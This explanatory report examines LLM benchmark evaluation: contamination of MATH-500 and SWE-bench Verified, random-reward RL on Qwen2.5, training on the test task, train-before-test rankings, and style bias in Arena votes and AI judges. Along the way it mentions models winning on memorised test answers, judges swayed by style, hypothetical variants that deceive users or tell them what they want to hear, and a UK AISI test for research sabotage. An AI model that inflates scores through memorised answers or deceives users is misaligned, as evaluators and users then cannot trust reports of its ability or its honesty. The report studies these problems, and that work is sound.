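| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, against 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed the text of 39.2% of them exactly. Mathematical skill can hardly explain these numbers, because it doesn't tell a model how the rest of a question is worded. The two AIME rows are a useful check, because the 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5's release.

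The test can falsely indicate a leak when it removes too little of each question. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Llama3.1-8B completed 10% of the problems exactly, although the model predates the competition. Those problems probably ended in stock phrases. The test can also miss leaks. A model that has learned a paraphrase, or only the answer, may be unable to reproduce the original wording, and a model fine-tuned for conversation may comment on the truncated question instead of finishing it.

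Another method is to compare scores on the old test with scores on newly written equivalents. A large drop suggests memorisation, whatever form the leak took, but the new questions may also be harder, since difficulty is hard to match well. Sorting the old questions by their similarity to the training data can also produce a gap with more than one explanation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a finding by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that scores on two coding benchmarks differed by 32 to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to pretraining data. Some of that gap may come from memory and some from practice on problems of the same kind, which isn't contamination.

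### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

Wu and colleagues used the leak to explain why RLVR had improved Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, a result Shao and colleagues reported in 2025. RLVR usually relies on an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then raises the probability of answers that earned more than the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If a coin flip decides each reward, a right answer is as likely to be reinforced as a wrong one, so the model should learn no mathematics from the rewards.

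When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, and so did rewards for wrong answers the model often gave. The same rewards either did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

The team then wrote a program to generate arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Each combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in a calculation of 1 to 20 steps. Many answers have long decimals, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. For correct rewards, the team instead gave partial credit according to the distance between the model's answer a and the true answer b:

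reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The team trained on 700 problems of a given length and tested on 300 others. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were marginal, and they faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

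Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The evidence is consistent with this, but the comparison has three weaknesses. First, much of the MATH-500 gain was adaptation to format. The base model scored far lower with a chat template than without one, and training mostly brought it back to the level it had already reached without the template. Second, the Llama model, which gained little from random rewards, had been through instruction training, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not. Qwen's own instruction-trained version also gained little. Third, long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new.

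In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for signs that it was retrieving stored answers. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. As training went on, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of question and answer. For Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both probabilities fell. The Qwen result is what one would expect if training had strengthened a shortcut to stored answers while slightly damaging the model's language ability.

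A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. Yan and colleagues traced the shortcut mainly to layers 18 to 20. To test this, they restored the original weights in part of those layers, and accuracy on the suspected leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. When they restored layers 21 and 22 instead, it fell by 6 points. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in every condition.

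The team also built a detector that weakens the relevant neurons only when a question looks memorised. It acted on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got right only after the training, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It did not act on any of 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

These interventions are better evidence than a comparison of scores, because the team changed the suspected mechanism and observed the result. However, the team had no access to the training data and treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. This rule would also count questions that the model had newly learned to solve. The label is also unstable. In the layer experiment, the original model got 78% of the suspected MATH-500 questions right, although the team had chosen them as questions that model got wrong.

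Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply after spurious training, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the benchmark's truncated problems. Either the model had learned those problems in another form, or something other than memory raised the scores.

### Gains that leaked answers cannot explain

Researchers also disagree about why random rewards would favour memorised answers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change exceeds, say, 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely should become more likely, and memorised answers consist of very likely tokens.

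Chen and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on MATH-500 without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, so it probably isn't the main cause of the gains.

Chen and colleagues also doubt the contamination explanation. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning from R1, on random rewards. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed as training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and possibly contaminated, made no similar gain. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards help strong models, whether or not those models have seen the test questions. But they also write that the distilled model's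 base and teacher show contamination on MATH-500, which makes the distilled model a poor control.

Their mathematical argument is incomplete too. If n of G sampled answers are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by an average of n(G − n)/G, compared with accurate rewards. For G = 16, the reduction is 3 whether the model gets 12 answers right or only 4. In both cases, random rewards produce no net push towards correct answers on average. The formula measures how much useful signal is lost, but doesn't explain why any model would improve.

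Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they tested on newly generated word problems, so the model had no stored answers to retrieve. They applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. Early versions barely improved. A version from the start of mid-training, a late stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

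Random rewards had an erratic effect across twelve versions from mid-training. The average change in score ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three versions. Mao and colleagues also tried replacing the training questions with random tokens while keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Random rewards still raised one version's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. This suggests that training brought out skills or habits of answering that the model already had.

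Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm, but those experiments used shorter answers, a learning rate five times lower and different training problems.

It is therefore quite clear that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but less clear how much of any later gain comes from that memory. A gain from random rewards doesn't prove a leak, since OLMo gained on problems that couldn't have leaked. Still, a higher MATH-500 score after fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model isn't good evidence of new mathematical ability, and that includes the large rise Hochlehnert and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

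### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affects tests of long practical tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and each project's own tests grade the fixes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

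One problem was bad grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features that the description did not include.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the official solution and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new information the replies revealed, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't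 revealed the answer itself, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact fix for one task when given only its ID number. This proves the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened overall, so nobody can work out how many points each model gained from it. Remembering a popular program's history is useful in real work, but it makes the test a poor guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar code. Epoch AI now also marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

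OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder leaks there, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, mostly because of the same kinds of grading errors. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so others can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

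### Defences and their costs

Developers can remove test questions from the data they control. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, screened their training examples against the benchmarks before fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of the examples. Screening a dataset of that size is good practice and takes little work, but it can't remove anything the base model learned earlier. The risk extends to newer models, since Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

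Benchmark creators can make filtering easier by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then search for the string and delete any document that contains it. This fails if developers don't filter for the string or if someone copies a question to a forum without it. Password protection keeps out ordinary web crawlers, but it also fails once someone reposts the contents.

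Private questions offer stronger protection. For GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which OpenAI admits takes a lot of resources. But secrecy makes errors harder for outsiders to find. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but, as Ganhotra points out, disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how they were checked. Two public benchmarks turned out to have many faults, so it would be unwise to assume that private ones have none.

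Adding new questions regularly lets a test stay public while limiting leaks, but each batch needs checking. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, about 1,430 reviews in total. Scores from different batches are also hard to compare because the difficulty changes. Computer-generated problems avoid most of this checking, since a program can produce thousands of them with known answers. They are practical only where a program can write both the question and the answer, which is much easier for arithmetic than for medical advice or honesty.

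When two variants share a base model, a fairly easy check is to see whether the gap between them remains on questions newer than that model. In the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, OpenThinker-7B's lead over the Qwen2.5 model it started from was as large on AIME'25 as on AIME'24. Questions leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining data can't explain the lead on AIME'25, because that test is newer than Qwen2.5.

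## Did fine-tuning add ability or only familiarity with the task?

Even if no test questions leaked, OpenThinker-7B's lead on AIME'25 may come mainly from learning how to approach this kind of test rather than from becoming better at mathematics. For instance, SFT on long worked solutions may have taught it to reason at length and then put its final answer where the grading program reads it. The Qwen2.5 model it started from may already have known enough mathematics but lost points because it hadn't learned to approach the test this way.

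Training on the test task means training on data that resembles a benchmark's tasks, without using its test questions. Differences in such training could account for much of the score gap between two variants of one base model.

### Why it isn't misconduct

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), and they treat the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It takes several forms. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the pretraining mix for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixes did well on benchmarks, which can favour test-like text even if nobody adds any on purpose.

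People want assistants that answer questions, so a developer who avoided training a model to do this would release a worse product. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors compare this training to athletes training at altitude. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies 2,340 metres above sea level, and the organisers responded by letting everyone do it. But developers prepare their models to different degrees, and a leaderboard score doesn't show how much preparation each model had.

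### Newer and older base models

The team scored 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K in the same way as version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models that used more computing power in pretraining score higher, so the team had to separate that effect from any advantage of being new. It fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Below the threshold c, models get the chance score r. Above it, accuracy rises in proportion to log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older models. Developers began reporting the practices above around that date. θ is therefore how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older models with the same compute.

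Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same data for each benchmark, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, often from chance level, while newer ones improved fairly little. The remaining gap was half a point on each test and not statistically significant. Models with more compute still did better, so the training had not simply pushed every model to the same score, and the equation relating compute to scores fitted more closely than before.

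To check their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors tried to produce the lead artificially. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data and compared them with the same models without that fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copies led by about as much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once both groups received further training on the task.

The second check used ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no significant lead under the usual scoring. That method compares the likelihood of each answer's full text, without listing the options in the prompt. When the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, listing all four options and asking the model to pick one, newer models were well ahead.

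| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal training (points) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, listed options | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, listed options | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

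The team also made the reverse change, scoring MMLU by the text of the answers, and the newer models' lead shrank to less than a point. This suggests that they were mostly better at multiple choice. If they had led because they knew more or had memorised the test, at least some of the lead should have survived the change of format.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides similar evidence on how facts become retrievable during pretraining. A model became competent at completing sentences with facts after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions after 868,000. A model can thus hold a fact that it retrieves in one format but not in another.

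The evidence that fine-tuning mostly added familiarity with the task is weaker for GSM8K than for MMLU. Multiple-choice questions from other tests would teach a model little of the law or medicine in MMLU, so giving every model the same training on them probably did add mostly familiarity. But training on 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K could easily have taught the older models some mathematics as well.

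### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors propose to give every model the same preparation before scoring it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 models with up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions each. For each of the 1,464 pairs of model and benchmark, they fine-tuned the model on the training questions at three different learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and scored it on the test questions.

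Nobody knows the true order of the models, so the team checked whether different benchmarks gave the same order. Kendall's τ measures this by taking every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 if one reverses the other to 1 if they are identical. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after equal training, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time after training, up from 76%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, much as the Open LLM Leaderboard did, raised the average τ only to 0.61.

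Some of the largest changes in rank involved base models and their own variants. On NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, Gemma-2-9B ranked 1st as released and its instruction-tuned variant ranked 17th. After equal training, they ranked 1st and 2nd. Qwen2.5-14B and its variant went from 2nd and 24th to 3rd and 4th. The variants had evidently not lost the knowledge, and had probably just learned to answer in a style that the scoring program didn't accept.

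However, the average of 0.76 overstates the agreement to expect when comparing variants. Much of that agreement arises because models with more pretraining compute do better on nearly everything. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, and among the Yi models, which had similar amounts of pretraining, only from 0.25 to 0.30. Variants of one base model share all of their pretraining, so their order may still differ between benchmarks after equal training. Either the differences between such models are too small to measure reliably, or the models are good at different things.

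Equal training could also make it less worthwhile to prepare a model for a particular test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a leaderboard as a game in which a developer's payoff is

reward for the model's rank − cost of extra training for the test.

A developer gains by overtaking the next model whenever the extra reward is worth the training needed. The overtaken developer then has a reason to respond, so the ranking never becomes stable. Additional training on a task brings diminishing gains, so if every model is first given a good amount of it, overtaking another model takes a lot more training.

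The team tested this on Winogrande with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Without equal training, 18 extra steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of equal training, changing it would have taken an estimated 384,668 extra steps. That estimate extends fitted curves more than a hundred times further than the team trained, so the only reliable finding is that equal training made the ranking harder to change. The models also ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and the ranking of two variants with nearly equal ability would be much easier to change.

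### Giving the base model the same chance

The procedure used by Zhang and his co-authors needs a suitable training set, which many benchmarks lack. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's is mostly reading comprehension. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) introduces a method that needs only one question with a known answer. "Alignment" in that title means fitting a model to a task, not alignment quality.

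The method has two stages, both using GRPO. In the first, the model practises on the one question with a known answer, which teaches it what a complete answer should look like. In the second, it answers each question in the benchmark 32 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If 14 of the 32 answers are "12" and the other 18 are all different, the training rewards "12", whether or not it is right. Nobody gives the model the correct answers in this stage, so it learns to give its own most common answer more consistently.

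Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math models with variants that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the variants of the 7-billion-parameter model beat their base by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel trained all the models the same way, that gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of its variants. Average gaps were also small for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four tests, including AIME 2025.

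DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Its SFT data came from a stronger model, R1, while RLVR only reinforces answers that the model itself produces. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length, so the lead may be larger than they measured. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that gains from this kind of SFT mostly carried over to a newer test.

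A base model's score can be very misleading. A version of Llama-3.2-3B had a published MATH-500 score of 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for a variant called Oat-Zero-3B. After equal training, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, which closed about nine tenths of the gap. The starting model must have been able to do far more mathematics than its score of 0.6% suggested.

The "before" scores come from the original papers, which used different set-ups, and this may have widened the initial gaps. The "after" scores don't have this problem. The models also trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure for several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost as well. Memorised answers may have helped the Qwen models on MATH-500, where even random rewards can raise their scores, but memorisation is a poor explanation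 for the results on AIME 2025.

The main difficulty is interpreting the base model's improvement. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their method is itself reinforcement learning, which was also used to make several of the variants. The experiment shows that most of these variants had gained little beyond what a short, nearly unsupervised training run could supply. It doesn't show that the base model was equally good before that run. A model that gives the right answer in 14 of 32 attempts is less useful than one that gives it every time, even if it could easily be trained to do the same.

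### Potential and present performance

Equal training measures potential, meaning how well a model does after adapting to a task, but most users run the model as its developer released it. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, accepts this and recommends ordinary scores to people who want a model that works immediately. Rankings after equal training are more useful to someone choosing a model to fine-tune further. For a user who downloads a variant of Llama-3.2-3B and runs it unchanged, the difference between 0.6% and 50% is real, whatever caused it. Chen and colleagues add that the procedure may not separate a model's ability to generalise from its capacity to adapt during the evaluation.

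Potential also depends on how the evaluator trains the models. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore change the result of a comparison by choosing data that suits one model. Wang and Heckel's own method uses a single labelled question, and changing that question moved the score by less than a point.

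The method can fail badly in other ways. When Wang and Heckel left out the labelled question for a small Qwen2.5 model on a test of diagnosing patients from clinical records, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because it was rewarded for agreeing with itself. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, where correct solutions can look so different that a majority vote means little.

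Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For a model with 0.6 billion weights on GSM8K, ordinary testing took 19 minutes, Wang and Heckel's method about two hours and SFT about ten. But outsiders can't freely retrain most closed commercial models, including many that people most want to compare. Zhang and his co-authors blame the providers for this, which is fair but doesn't help anyone who has to choose a model now.

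Another option is a test that works on both base and chat models without retraining. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, cut sentences from scientific papers just before a technical term and recorded how highly a model ranked that term among all possible next tokens. For example, one prompt ends with "the use of an Experience", and the correct continuation is "Replay", which completes the name of a reinforcement learning technique. Instruction tuning generally lowered the measured knowledge across six model families and four fields.

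That finding may also reflect familiarity with the task. Base models continue documents throughout pretraining, while chat models have since learned to respond to users. A chat variant could therefore rank the right term lower even if fine-tuning hasn't reduced its knowledge of the subject. Multiple choice tends to favour the fine-tuned model and sentence completion probably favours the base model, so a difference that appears in both formats is much better evidence of a change in knowledge.

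### Equal training in tests of alignment

Equal training is much harder to justify in a test of alignment, because the training may change the tendency that the test is meant to measure. The chat variant of Yi-1.5-34B scored 8.4 points higher than its base model on TruthfulQA. Suppose an evaluator trained both models on similar questions with true answers and the gap disappeared. The two models would have equal potential to avoid common falsehoods, but anyone who downloaded the original base model would still get more falsehoods from it than from the original chat model.

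Majority voting, which rewards whatever each model does most often, would distort the comparison in a different way. If one variant deceives the user in 60% of its answers to a prompt and another does so in 40%, this training would lead the first to deceive nearly always and the second almost never. Training both on honest answers could bring both rates close to zero. In either case, a user could not learn the models' original rates from the results.

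Alignment tests need to predict what a model will do in actual use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether models sabotage research and compares its test scenarios with records of real deployments to see how well the scenarios represent real use. Retraining a model before the test would make the results a weaker guide to real use, since the tested model would no longer be the one deployed.

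Retraining can still show how easily someone could remove a model's good behaviour, which is a separate safety question. This matters for openly released models because anyone can fine-tune them. Two variants might behave equally well when released, yet one might start helping with crimes after 100 training examples and the other only after 10,000.

A more limited form of equal training might help when an alignment test has an unfamiliar format. Equal training on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks removed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice had to match the type of task, but not the particular test. An evaluator could let both variants practise on multiple-choice geography questions, then test them on honesty. But even harmless practice might change a model's behaviour, and the equal-training experiments measured only ability. The evaluator would need to compare each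 variant's ordinary conversations before and after the practice to check that its honesty hadn't changed.

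## Do human votes and AI judges reward better answers or better style?

Open-ended requests, such as for a wedding speech or career advice, have no answer key, so evaluators usually put two models' answers side by side and ask which is better. They may ask a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. A variant can win by sounding good, even if its answer is no better. This risk matters especially for fine-tuned models because preference optimisation trains them on the same kind of comparison.

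### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called simply Arena, holds the best-known public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a ranking. It gives each model i a single rating Rᵢ, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

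A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The 400 comes from the chess Elo system, which uses the same formula but adjusts the ratings after every game, so the order of games affects the result.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.24 million votes in its text ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Under the rating formula, Carbon's expected win rate against Argon is 1/(1 + 10^(−7/400)), or 51%. Carbon would beat the 15th-place model, which had 1,493 points, 55% of the time, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, 78% of the time. Voters may therefore only slightly prefer one model to another ranked many places below it.

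The ranking also includes variants of one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, from NVIDIA (298th), Meta (300th) and the Allen Institute for AI (311th). Voters apparently like NVIDIA's version slightly better, but their votes don't record why.

A single rating per model also hides differences between voters. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, fitted separate Bradley–Terry ratings for 115 Chatbot Arena users. On average, a user's ranking had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. That probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the average user had entered only 59 prompts, which is about six comparisons for each of the 20 models. Elo ratings from the same votes gave a correlation of 0.43, so much of the disagreement is likely to be noise. Users' tastes surely differ, but these data can't show by how much.

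### How an AI judge compares two answers

Collecting votes is slow, so many developers use AI judges instead. Arena-Hard-Auto is a popular test of this kind. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe how its original version works:

1. A fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, answers 500 prompts. The model under test answers the same prompts.
2. The judge, GPT-4-1106-preview, receives a prompt, both answers and instructions on what to value. It writes its own answer first, then reasons about the other two and gives a verdict on a five-point scale.
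3. The judge compares the two answers again in the opposite order, because AI judges can favour an answer for its position.
4. The software combines the 1,000 verdicts using a Bradley–Terry model and reports a win rate against the baseline. It also resamples the verdicts to estimate a confidence interval.

The total score varies less between runs than the individual verdicts do. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reran a newer version of the test with the same prompts, answers and judge, at temperature zero. The total moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss. Switches in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, and only 2% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Yorke had chosen two models that were almost level, so most pairs would probably give more consistent results. Still, three identical runs ranked the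 same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of the prompts changed outcome, compared with about 20% when the instructions stayed the same. The instruction affected individual verdicts, but the total moved by only half a point. A version that asked for a verdict without reasoning, and dropped several other instructions, lowered the total by 4.1 points and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

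### Style and substance in variants of Llama-3-8B

In the key historical study of style in these verdicts, Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto to compare variants of Llama-3-8B, a Meta base model with 8 billion weights, along with a few other models. They changed the judge's instructions so that it also rated style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness.

Across the models, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The same judge gave all the ratings, so a good overall impression may have raised every one of them, and these figures don't prove that style determined the verdicts.

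The team's second experiment is better evidence because it changed only the answers. The researchers altered the best-scoring variant's answers in one of four ways and had a judge score them again.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important factual error in each | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

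A score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the factual errors and to less than 2 with the sarcasm. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers changed only one fact in each answer, while GPT-4o-mini rewrote the whole answer to make it obnoxious, which most human readers would also dislike. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, and a stronger model might have caught more of the errors. The result for short answers is harder to dismiss because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to keep every factual claim. A 13% penalty is still very small for getting something important wrong in every answer.

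Feuer and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard's ranking of eight leading models with other rankings. The correlation was 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench, whose questions have known answers and change regularly, and 0.40 with Stanford's HELM collection of standard tests. Eight models are too few to conclude much, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 would run from about −0.4 to 0.9.

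### SOS-Bench and its definition of honesty

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") as an alternative to AI judges. It combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, 152,380 test items in total, and reports scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The team treats these as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and defines one model as better aligned than another if it does better on all three.

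They then scored variants of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO. Tulu, Magpie and UltraChat are the datasets used for SFT.

| Further training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
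| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard scores of all three variants and more than doubled two of them. It also lowered all three variants' world knowledge scores, so by the team's definition it made none of them better aligned. Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench also ranked some variants in opposite orders. After SFT alone, the Tulu variant beat the Magpie variant on all three parts of SOS-Bench, but its Arena-Hard score was less than a quarter of the Magpie variant's.

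That conflict is real, but it doesn't show that SOS-Bench is right about alignment. The benchmark's weakest point is that it equates honesty with world knowledge. Feuer and colleagues concede that there is more to honesty, but argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. Knowledge does help a model give true answers, but it doesn't make the model honest, and a model that knows very little can still be honest about that.

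Suppose variant A gets 70% on an exam but tells users whatever they want to hear, while variant B gets 60% and admits when it is unsure. SOS-Bench would rank A as more honest. But world knowledge is a capability, while honesty is a propensity. The drop after DPO is therefore evidence that the variants knew less or had become worse at showing what they knew, not that they had become less truthful with users.

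### Correcting for length and style

If voters are partial to long and neatly formatted answers, a statistician can estimate that effect and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that started Chatbot Arena, did this by adding four style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here β is a model's strength, σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and each z is the difference between the two answers in length, headers, lists or bold text. The γs measure how much each feature sways the vote, and the program estimates them together with the strengths. For length, the difference is

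(lengthᵢ − lengthⱼ) / (lengthᵢ + lengthⱼ),

which LMSYS then rescales. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same.

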